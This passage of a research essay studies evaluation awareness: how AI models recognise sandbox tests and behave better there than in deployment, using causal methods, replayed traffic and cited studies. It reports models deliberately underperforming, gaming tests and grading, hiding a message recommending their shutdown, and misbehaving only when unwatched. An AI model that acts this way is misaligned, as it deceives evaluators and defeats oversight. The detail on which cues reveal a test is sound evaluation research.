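Deleting every statement in both arms gives an estimate of a third quantity, the controlled direct effect. This is the difference between the arms when no unit makes a statement, including the always-recognising units that would normally make one in both. The gaps of 7.0 and 65.3 points are closest to this effect. They are not principal effects, because the editing puts units in a condition that neither arm produces on its own.

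A short study by UK AISI's Model Transparency Team shows that an analysis of strata and an editing experiment can give different impressions. It used another Nemotron model trained to associate type hints with tests. The model added type hints in about 70% of test runs and 12% of deployment runs. Almost all of the excess came from runs in which the model mentioned the test, so the behaviour seemed to depend on the mention. The researcher then took runs with a mention and resampled them up to 20 times until it disappeared. Type hints still appeared about half the time, far above the usual rate of about 10%.

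The first result is compatible with the second. About 60% of the test runs contained both a statement and type hints, so at most 40% contained no statement. About 10% of all test runs had type hints but no statement, so type hints appeared in at least 25% of the runs without a statement, which is at least twice the deployment rate.

Resampling also partly selects which runs are studied. If the researcher restarts a response from the beginning until it contains no statement about being tested, the run that remains is one that would have contained none anyway, and such runs may differ from the others in how the model approaches the task. Restarting just before the first such statement avoids some of this selection but keeps the earlier reasoning, which may already favour type hints without mentioning a test.

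Zhuang and Aranguri met a related problem when they cut a sentence about testing from Qwen3-32B's reasoning and let the model continue. In some continuations the model brought up the test again, and it refused more often in these. Excluding them would not help, because the comparison would then be between runs that kept the sentence, where the model raised the idea and moved on, and runs without it, where the model never took up the idea. Zhuang and Aranguri conclude that a clean test would probably have to suppress the idea throughout the reasoning instead of cutting a single sentence.

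### A figure of 99.3% and the runs behind it

Replacing the whole reasoning text avoids that problem but changes much more than recognition. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) compared prompts that gave models a reason to do badly on purpose with a control prompt that gave them a reason to do well. When a model answered correctly under the control prompt but wrongly under one of the others, Chaudhary replaced the reasoning from the wrong run with the reasoning from the correct one. In 99.3% of 2,419 such cases, the original reasoning showed signs of deliberate underperformance and the replacement restored the correct answer. The paper concludes that the reasoning caused the failures.

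In the paper's arithmetic example, the replacement reasoning works out the sum and names the correct option. A model given this text only has to copy the answer, so the recovery does not show that removing thoughts about the test would have been enough. Both prompts also state that the model's score will have consequences, so they differ in what they encourage, not in whether they reveal the test.

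The 2,419 runs are also a selected group. Chaudhary chose them by their outcomes under both prompts, whereas a principal stratum for recognition would group runs by recognition under both prompts and let the outcomes vary. Chaudhary's selection excludes every run in which the model planned to fail but answered correctly. Chaudhary separately reports 1,097 such runs, nearly a third of all runs whose reasoning showed a plan to fail. On the exam questions in MMLU, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in 382 of 489 runs with a plan to fail. The 99.3% applies only to failures that had already happened, so it gives little information about how often thinking about a test changes what a model does.

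## Comparison runs: real deployment records and sandboxes with separable parts

Announcing a test or editing a model's reasoning changes what happens inside a test, but only deployment runs can show what the model does outside one. An evaluator who has deployment runs on tasks comparable to those in the sandbox can subtract one misbehaviour rate from the other to get the sandbox's total effect. This requires no strata, so principal stratification seems unnecessary. It also seems useless to an evaluator who has no deployment runs, because every principal effect is a difference between the sandbox and deployment arms, and can't be estimated in any stratum without deployment data.

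*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toy example of why test data can't fill the empty arm. An agent has to cross a grid that contains fatal lava tiles. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the deployment layouts. An agent that avoids the lava only where it sees guardrails would pass every test, just as a careful agent would. For the same reason, the sandbox runs in the invented example of 1,000 units could only narrow the deployment rate to between 4% and 64%, even with two strong assumptions.

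### What strata add once there are deployment runs

The total effect doesn't show where the suppression comes from, or whether it would be the same in another sandbox. The second question matters because evaluators can rarely collect new deployment data for every test they build.

In the invented example, the sandbox lowers misbehaviour by 9 points, all of it in the 500 sandbox-only units. Suppose the evaluator makes the files and users more realistic, and the share of units in which the model recognises the test falls from 60% to 30%. The 100 always-recognising units remain, which leaves 200 sandbox-only units. If these are typical of the original 500, the new sandbox will understate misbehaviour by 200 × 18 ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 points. If a broken tool had caused the 9-point drop instead, the new sandbox would still understate misbehaviour by 9 points. The total effect of the first sandbox is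 the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't use it to choose between the two predictions.

The 3.6-point prediction depends on which units still trigger recognition. In the example with tempting and plain tasks, the sandbox lowered misbehaviour by 28 points on tempting sandbox-only units and by 3 points on plain ones. The new sandbox would therefore understate misbehaviour by 5.6 points if all 200 remaining units are tempting, and by 0.6 points if all are plain. An evaluator needs to know which kinds of task a stratum contains, as well as its size and average effect, before applying the estimate to another test.

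### Building a deployment arm from public transcripts

An outside evaluator without access to a company's records might use public ones. *EvalDetectBench* shows how difficult this is. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 mostly from real use, including donated coding sessions and shared chat links. Its researchers asked 12 models which transcripts came from evaluations. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so all of them did far better than chance.

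The judges respond partly to features of a transcript that have nothing to do with testing. Each of six models judged deployment transcripts from all six, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of judge and writer. Although every transcript came from real use, the model that wrote it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how evaluation-like the transcripts seemed. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like deployment.

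The cause could have been the models' styles or the kinds of task their users bring. To find out which, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the model's first reply, then replaced that reply with one written by the judge. Opus 4.5's conversations looked the most like deployment with the original replies, but the same user messages looked the most like evaluation with the judges' own replies. Opus 4.5's style had therefore made its conversations look more like deployment, by enough to outweigh the opposite effect of its users' tasks.

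Resampling, which means deleting the end of a conversation and having another model rewrite it, did not remove the original writer's influence in *EvalDetectBench*. The original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance after the judges had rewritten between one and nine messages, with no steady decline. The researchers recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the judge, or from one with similar scores. They also warn that a public collection is unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

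These percentages come from asking models about transcripts, so they don't measure recognition during a task. They do show a problem with the assumption that each arm comes in a single version. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states a version of this assumption for agents, called consistency, which requires the observed run to be the one that the assigned treatment would produce. A transcript by another model isn't the tested model's deployment outcome, and a resampled one is the tested model's response to a conversation that another model helped to write.

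Even with the right model, the evaluator has to specify the scaffold, the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. It recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested.

### Replayed traffic compared with production

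Developers can do better with their own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes everything after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. This makes it possible to compare traditional tests, replayed conversations and production. For GPT-5.2, the traditional tests were far from production on three measures of evaluation awareness:

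| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the run an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model states that it is being evaluated (alignment tests only) | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production.

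The sizes of the strata would depend heavily on the measure. Suppose each row gave recognition rates for the same units in both arms. At least 93% of the units would then be sandbox-only under the first row, and between 1% and 27% under the third row with monotonicity. Neither calculation describes a real set of units, because the traditional tests and the production conversations are different tasks. Replay largely solves this problem because the same conversation can appear in both arms.

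The cleanest comparison comes from having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. Both settings then have the same model and conversations, so the difference in misbehaviour rates is the total effect of the replay environment. OpenAI's researchers found that this effect caused most of their largest forecasting errors. Before they knew GPT-5.4's results, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The production rate was 35.2. They suspect that the replays generated text through different software from production, a mismatch they have since fixed. Without such differences, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

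The replay environment appears to have hidden most of a behaviour while looking realistic. The awareness measures come from GPT-5.2, so recognition could still be the cause for GPT-5.4, but a software difference is more likely. If so, this is a real example of the exclusion restriction failing, since the environment changed behaviour without changing recognition. An evaluator who checked only how realistic the replays looked would have missed it.

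Replay was still more informative than a set of difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

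Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulated audits from the first user message of each of 50 real coding sessions, then asked the tested model whether the original or the simulated transcript was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the simulation half the time. With the best single method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it less than 20% of the time. Both transcripts had the same task, so the models must have told them apart by the environment or the course of the conversation.

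OpenAI came much closer to 50% with about 120,000 sessions by its own employees. A model that imitated the tools' responses fooled a GPT-5.4-based judge only 11.6% of the time without extra help. That rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the right moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The two tests are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's judge compared only the last turn and Ahlqvist and colleagues' models compared whole transcripts. But the result suggests that people who hold detailed records can use them to make a convincing sandbox.

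### Acts too rare to compare

Deployment records are least useful for the acts that worry evaluators most, because those acts are rare. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including even one case. They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 replies, and wanted to be nearly certain of seeing any new kind at least ten times. This was possible only for kinds that occur at least once in every 35,000 replies.

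Estimating the effect of a sandbox takes more cases than detecting a behaviour does. An act that occurs once per 100,000 replies would appear about seven times in a sample of 700,000. With seven cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0.4 to 2.1 per 100,000. If a sandbox halved the rate, a sample of the same size would contain three or four cases, and chance could easily explain the difference. Seven cases are also far too few to divide among strata.

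If deployment records include conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, developers could replay more of them and then reweight the results to match ordinary traffic. But a model that has never had access to its own weights in deployment has no deployment outcome for stealing them, however many conversations its developer records.

The sandbox arm can have nearly as few cases. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments in which a model could take actions that humans would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. Their first versions typically produced no cases, so they changed the environments until some appeared. Even then, Claude Opus 4.5 took no such actions in nine of the 11. Changing an environment until a model misbehaves also makes the resulting rate a poor guide to ordinary use. They therefore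 study how the rate changes when they alter one feature of the environment, and treat the rate itself as less informative.

### Splitting the sandbox into cues and restrictions

Stensrud and colleagues, who are among the critics of unobservable strata, propose splitting the treatment instead of the patients. Their main example is the effect of chemotherapy on quality of life among patients who survive. One part of the treatment attacks the cancer and so affects survival. Another causes side effects such as mouth ulcers, which affect quality of life but not survival. If drug companies could supply the two parts separately, a four-arm trial (both parts, either one alone, or neither) would show what each does.

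Such a trial would make comparing survivors legitimate. Among patients who receive the same cancer-fighting part, the same people survive whether or not they also receive the part with the side effects. The difference in quality of life between survivors who receive the part with the side effects and survivors who don't is a conditional separable effect.

A sandbox divides into cues that reveal the test, such as stale files or an implausible user, and restrictions that block actions, such as a missing network connection. Whether the model recognises the test then plays the role that death plays in clinical uses of principal stratification. An evaluator would run the model under all four combinations of cues on or off and restrictions on or off.

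Take the invented 1,000 units again, and suppose that the restrictions stop half of all misbehaviour, whether or not the model recognises the test:

| Cues | Restrictions | Recognition | Misbehaviour in all units | Misbehaviour in unrecognised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10% | 14.2% | 15.6% |
| Off | On | 10% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| On | Off | 60% | 5.2% | 10% |
| On | On | 60% | 2.6% | 5% |

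The first row represents deployment and the last represents the full sandbox, so the total effect is −11.6 points. On their own, the cues lower misbehaviour by 9 points and the restrictions by 7.1. These add up to more than 11.6 because the restrictions can't block an act that the cues have already prevented. The restrictions account for 7.1 points if the evaluator adds them first and 2.6 if they are added last. No single way to split the total effect into blocking and recognition is correct, so an evaluator should report all four rates.

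The last column can be used to compare unrecognised runs with and without the restrictions, provided the cues are held fixed. With the cues on, the same 400 units go unrecognised whether or not the restrictions are on, and the effect of the restrictions on them is 5 − 10 = −5 points. With the cues off, the same 900 units go unrecognised, and the effect is −7.8 points. An evaluator can list the runs in either of these groups, which is impossible for a principal stratum. Comparing unrecognised runs in deployment (15.6%) with those in the full sandbox (5%) is still wrong, because those two groups contain different units.

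In this example, the −5 points are also the principal effect of the full sandbox in never-recognising units. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the two kinds of effect are equal when monotonicity and the assumptions below hold.

### The isolation assumptions

- Restrictions have no effect on recognition in any unit. An evaluator can check this by comparing recognition rates with the restrictions on and off, while keeping the cues the same. Different rates refute the assumption. Equal rates don't prove it, since the model might recognise the test more often on some tasks and less often on others.
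- Cues affect misbehaviour only through recognition. Replacing fake files with realistic ones could violate this by giving the model something worth stealing.
- The two parts together reproduce the original treatments. Turning both on must have the same result as the original sandbox, and turning both off must have the same result as deployment.

Stensrud and colleagues call the first assumption partial isolation, and the first two together full isolation. The effect of the restrictions in unrecognised runs requires only the first assumption. Interpreting that effect as everything the sandbox does to those runs other than through recognition also requires the second.

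They call the third the modified treatment assumption, and it brings back the problem of missing deployment data. An evaluator can test it with six arms, the four combinations and the two original treatments, but one of the original treatments is deployment. Without deployment runs, the experiment shows only the effects of the cues and restrictions that the evaluator thought to vary. A sandbox with both turned off may still contain cues that nobody has noticed. If the act is dangerous, the evaluator can't really remove the restrictions either, and would have to use an imitation service that appears to work.

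An evaluator with only the two original arms can sometimes estimate the missing combinations, but only by recording every feature that influences both recognition and misbehaviour. For the tempting and plain tasks, Stensrud and colleagues' formula gives 10% for unrecognised runs with the cues on and the restrictions off, by the same arithmetic as with principal scores. The advantage is that a later experiment that varies the cues and restrictions separately could show the estimate to be wrong, whereas no experiment could disprove an assumption about how one run would turn out in both arms.

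### When a restriction gives the test away

The first assumption is fragile because a blocked action is itself a clue that the model is being tested. Suppose that, with the cues on, the restrictions cause the model to recognise the test in 100 of the 400 units where it otherwise wouldn't. The model finds the dead connection only when it tries to use it, so these are units where it misbehaves often, say 25% of the time without the restrictions. In the other 300 it misbehaves 5% of the time, and the restrictions halve that to 2.5%. Without the restrictions, the average across all 400 units is 10%. Comparing unrecognised runs would then give 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 points, three times the true effect of −2.5 points in the 300 units that remain unrecognised. The evaluator would at least have a warning, because recognition would rise from 60% to 70%.

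Järviniemi and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is a practical concern. They varied 12 features of their environments independently, as far as each environment allowed, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The feature closest to a restriction was whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. In one environment, for example, they told the model that staff would review emails to outside addresses before sending them. This feature had little effect on unsanctioned behaviour, but in the Claude 4.5 models it changed how often the model mentioned being tested. That change was about as large as the change produced by threats to the model or by conflicts between its goals and those of humans.

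Those effects changed the odds of recognition by a factor of at most about two, which would raise a recognition rate from 10% to 18%. That is enough to make a comparison of unrecognised runs unreliable. The evidence concerns stated recognition, and the models mostly read about an obstacle instead of encountering one, so a real technical block could have a larger or smaller effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues estimate each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

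probability of unsanctioned action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

Here b is the starting level for a model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Under this formula, a feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by the same amount whatever the other features are. This fits the invented two-by-two example well, since the restrictions multiply the odds by 0.46 with the cues off and 0.49 with them on. It would fit badly if the restrictions mattered only when the model hadn't recognised the test. An evaluator who wants to separate blocking from recognition should therefore add a term for their combination.

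"Restrictions" can also cover several things. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies how an environment responds when an agent tries to use a tool for a misaligned purpose. The environment either blocks the action, allows it but issues strong warnings and an audit alert, or offers only mild resistance. Moving from the first setting to the second removes the block but adds a warning that someone may be watching, so it changes both a restriction and a cue.

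Cues also vary in their effects. In coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their method of revising the auditor's messages with running the model inside real coding software, and also combined the two. Using real software made transcripts harder to distinguish from deployment but hardly changed how often the models mentioned a test, while revising the messages reduced such mentions in every model. Combining the methods gave the most realistic transcripts in the high-stakes scenarios but brought no further gain in the audits based on ordinary coding sessions. An evaluator can't assume that an effect measured with one set of cues or tasks holds for another.

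If the cue under study is a benchmark-like layout, a probe's score for test recognition may rise just because the layout changed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates format from test context in a two-by-two set of prompts and finds that linear probes respond overwhelmingly to format.

Changing the cues may also leave behaviour unchanged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for tests of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. The share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than a real transcript rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. Recognising the audits may not have been suppressing reward hacking, or the models may still have recognised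 most of them, since 32.8% is well below the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

### Blocking an action by coin flip

In a sandbox, an evaluator can protect the first isolation assumption by waiting until survival has been settled to decide whether to apply the restriction. Stensrud and colleagues point out that, under partial isolation, the part of the treatment that doesn't affect survival could just as well be given then.

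Sawarni and colleagues developed a suitable method for a different purpose. They let an agent work until it reaches a chosen kind of decision, record everything it has done so far, and then randomly decide whether to intervene. In a simulated customer-service task, a coin flip determined whether a proposed tool call ran directly or went to review first. In coding tasks with impossible tests, they randomly gave the agent neutral or adversarial feedback after a failed attempt. They estimate that adversarial feedback made the agent more likely to make forbidden changes to the tests in some situations, including when it had nearly finished and the tests contradicted each other.

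To study blocking, an evaluator could wait until the model tries to upload a file it shouldn't, note whether it has already recognised the test, and then randomly decide whether the upload fails or appears to succeed. The failure can't have affected recognition up to that point, so the evaluator can safely compare runs in which the model had not yet recognised the test. The comparison shows how blocking affects the rest of the run, including whether the model gives up, looks for another route or begins to suspect a test, and how much later misbehaviour an evaluator misses when a plan fails at its second step. It doesn't measure the first attempt, because that has already happened in both groups.

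## Models retrained between tests: strata that change

Varying a sandbox's cues and restrictions shows how the sandbox affects one version of a model. A task's principal stratum is also fixed only for one version, run with a particular system prompt, set of tools and reasoning setting. Retraining can change whether the model recognises a test on a given task, how it behaves when it does, or both. A task in the never-recognising stratum for one version may be in the sandbox-only stratum for the next.

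### Recognition at successive stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are useful for studying this because their developers publish checkpoints, or saved copies, from each stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared four checkpoints at two model sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and further training produces the final reasoning model. The table gives the share of answers to MASK prompts with any sign that the model recognised a test:

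| Checkpoint | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Probes could already separate tests from deployment in both base models, before most of these signs appeared. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation and changed the activation direction that distinguishes the two, but later training barely changed it. In the 32B model, signs of recognition still rose by more than half between preference training and the final model, perhaps only because the model wrote down its recognition more often.

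The rise to 6.1% came entirely from signs that the judge scored as weak or ambiguous, which went from 0.4% to 6.0% of answers. Clearer signs fell from 0.5% to 0.1%. The base model also answered without reasoning first, so it had less opportunity to show recognition.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found larger swings on 444 adversarial safety prompts. About 1.2% of reasoning texts mentioned a test at the end of pretraining. Mentions were common after supervised fine-tuning and much rarer after preference training, then rose by about half during the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk also compared refusal rates between runs of the same question with and without a mention. The difference varied widely during training and seemed to grow in the final stage, though the estimates were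 noisy. Training may therefore have changed both how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test and how its behaviour differed when it did.

OpenAI reports a similar rise in o3 in its post on reasoning about tests. During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model stated it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment tasks.

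OpenAI's post also reports on a broader category, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. Later training moved the results of two tests in opposite directions. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late checkpoint and the released model, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. A single correction for the new version would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tests. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had become better behaved or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

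### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A change of settings can matter as much as retraining. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked each version questions about whether it would accept more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. The aligned response was to decline. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to a version trained only on correct advice:

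| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model looked unchanged until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the shift grew steadily with the share of harmful data, although the shift at 25% could be due to chance. Readings of the model's internal state, taken before it reasoned, also moved steadily with that share.

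Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to bad answers and then hid them, since its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Test recognition doesn't seem to explain the result either. With reasoning on, each medical version mentioned being tested in 11% to 15% of its responses, and answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no more or less than the others. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning.

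The reasoning setting is therefore part of the treatment. Suppose an evaluator tests the 75% version with reasoning on, and a company deploys it with reasoning off to save money. Kaplan's figures imply that about 5% of its answers to these questions would not be aligned in the sandbox, compared with about 43% in deployment. If the evaluator assumed the exclusion restriction, they would wrongly attribute this 38-point gap to recognition. For the version trained on correct advice, the same difference in settings produces a gap of only about 9 points. So retraining could make the sandbox results about four times as misleading, even if the sandbox didn't change.

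Kaplan's main experiments also select on a post-treatment variable, whether the model answered within its token limit. When it didn't, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of questions for the version trained on correct advice and on 40% for the version trained only on harmful advice. A separate experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and the 75% version then showed a detectable shift of 4.4 points. Kaplan suspects that discarding the longest attempts had hidden part of the change.

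Harmless training can change strata too. With reasoning off, the version trained on correct medical advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. In a sabotage test like UK AISI's, a change that large would alter which tasks have a sabotage outcome at all. These results come from two small models, mostly with one training run per data mixture, so the size of the effects in larger models is unknown.

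### Choosing a checkpoint by its sandbox score

Developers often have to choose between checkpoints before they have any deployment data. Suppose that checkpoint B has the rates from the invented example of 1,000 units, and that checkpoint A, also invented, comes from earlier in the same training run:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in the sandbox | 8% | 5.2% |
| Misbehaviour in deployment | 10% | 14.2% |
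| Suppression by the sandbox | 2 points | 9 points |

A developer who chooses by sandbox score picks B. It looks 2.8 points better than A but is 4.2 points worse in deployment.

A larger test does not help, because the error here is a bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that small test sets reorder checkpoints by luck and considers fewer than 500 samples too few for choosing a checkpoint, but that advice deals with chance errors. With 100 sandbox runs per checkpoint, B would get the better score about 79% of the time. With 1,000 runs, it would do so more than 99% of the time, making the wrong choice almost certain.

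Discarding the runs in which the model recognised the test doesn't reveal the better checkpoint either. Suppose A has these strata, which fit its rates in the table above:

| Stratum for checkpoint A | Units | Misbehaviour in the sandbox | Misbehaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-recognising | 700 | 10% | 10% |
| Sandbox-only | 200 | 4% | 14% |
| Always-recognising | 100 | 2% | 2% |

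Both checkpoints misbehave in 10% of the runs where they don't recognise the sandbox, so they appear equally good. Under monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, the sandbox runs alone put A's rate of misbehaviour in deployment between 7% and 37%, and B's between 4% and 64%. Because A's range lies within B's, the developer can't rank the checkpoints from these runs.

Selection by sandbox score does not always do harm. The score can be written as

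sandbox rate = deployment rate − suppression

so a low score may come from good behaviour in deployment or from strong suppression. If the two vary independently and by similar amounts across checkpoints, about half of any improvement in the score will carry over to deployment on average. Less will carry over if the checkpoints that misbehave most in deployment are also the ones the sandbox suppresses most, which is plausible because they have more misbehaviour to suppress. From A to B, deployment misbehaviour rises by 4.2 points and suppression by 7, so the score improves while the model gets worse. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, saw the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour widen in a purpose-built model that they trained and selected using only monitored runs.

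The developer may never discover the mistake, because the deployment records after release will show B's rate of 14.2% but no rate for A.

### Test results that feed back into training

No interference between units is a reasonable assumption for a fixed model with no memory of earlier runs. But if developers use test results to decide how to train the next version, a sandbox run on one task can affect that version's behaviour on every task, in both arms.

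Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* that training can improve a test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling Anthropic's honeypot tests, which give a model the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the assistant did not misbehave reduced misbehaviour on those tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

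Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, lowered the honeypot rate just as much and gave better results in the audits. So training guided by test results can improve behaviour more widely, depending on the training data. The audits are also tests, so neither result shows how much behaviour changed in deployment.

Interference can also run from deployment to the sandbox. OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests, then train models to do better on them. A model that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is watching would avoid this correction, so the process could favour such models.

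Models can also learn about tests from text in their training data. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the honeypot scenarios, so the models could not have learned about the scenarios from pretraining data. Developers can't be sure of this for models trained later.

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* shows that training models on artificial documents about tests can change how they behave when tested. The cooperative documents were about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs about deployment behaviour. In GPT-4.1-mini, they closed a 5% gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. Documents with the opposite message widened the gap to 20%, and control documents left it unchanged. In two of the seven settings, however, the cooperative documents did only about as well as the control documents. If similar text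 reached a model's ordinary training data, it could change the principal effects even if the model still recognised exactly the same tests.

Training data can also include answers in which another model recognises a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts used in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training for Olmo 3. DeepSeek-R1 had written the example answers for fine-tuning, and 21% of them mentioned a test.

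The same data do not clearly explain why mentions of a test fell during preference training. Only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, and Bharadwaj and Kirk think this lower rate taught the model to mention tests less often. A reader's comment on their post objects that preference training depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. Only 1.6% of the rejected answers mentioned a test, so on this view the training should have made mentions more common.

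An evaluator could measure part of this interference by withholding a random half of the test tasks, and their results, from the people who train the model. If the next version misbehaved less on the shared half, the difference would show how much training on a task changes behaviour on that task. It would not show the effect on tasks in general, because training on the shared half may also change behaviour on the withheld half. Measuring that would require another copy of the model trained without any test results, which would be expensive for a large model.

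### What to measure again after retraining

Suppose the developer has data from both arms for checkpoint A but only sandbox runs for checkpoint B, and wants to forecast B's deployment rate. The forecast depends on what the developer carries over from A:

| Carried over from A | Forecast for B in deployment |
|---|---|
| Total suppression of 2 points | 7.2% |
| Recognition rate in deployment, and the effect in sandbox-only units | 10.2% |
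| True rate, for comparison | 14.2% |

The second forecast uses B's own recognition rate in the sandbox, 60%. Subtracting A's recognition rate in deployment, 10%, gives a sandbox-only share of 50%. If the effect in that stratum were −10 points, as it was for A, the sandbox would lower B's misbehaviour rate by 5 points. This forecast is better than carrying over the total, but it still misses 4 points because the effect in B's sandbox-only units is −18 points.

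The change from −10 to −18 may reflect a different mix of tasks rather than an effect of retraining on any particular task. B has 500 sandbox-only tasks and A has 200, so at least 300 of B's sandbox-only tasks were in a different stratum under A. To follow a fixed group, the evaluator would have to sort tasks by recognition in all four combinations of checkpoint and environment, which gives 16 possible strata. With repeated runs, the evaluator could instead estimate four recognition probabilities for each task.

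Some information remains valid after retraining. The old estimates still describe the old version under its old settings, which matters if customers continue to use it. Features of the tasks that don't depend on the model, such as whether a task offers an obvious opportunity to cheat, stay the same, as does the list of actions the sandbox blocks. But evaluators have to estimate the effect of blocking again, because it depends on how often the new version attempts those actions.

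The evaluator also needs to re-estimate recognition rates, stratum sizes, principal scores and principal effects, and should repeat any checks of monotonicity and the exclusion restriction. Detectors need recalibrating too, because unrelated training could shift the readings of a probe for test recognition. A similar shift occurred in Kaplan's experiments, where training on correct advice moved an internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the later addition of harmful content did, although it did not make the model's behaviour less aligned on the self-interest questions.

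An unchanged sandbox score is not a good reason to skip this work, since the version trained on 75% harmful data also looked unchanged with reasoning on. The evaluator can repeat the sandbox measurements before release, with reasoning both on and off if customers can choose between them. The deployment measurements have to wait for real use, except for what the evaluator can learn by replaying conversations. Until then, any forecast for the new version depends on assuming that some part of the old version's response has stayed the same.
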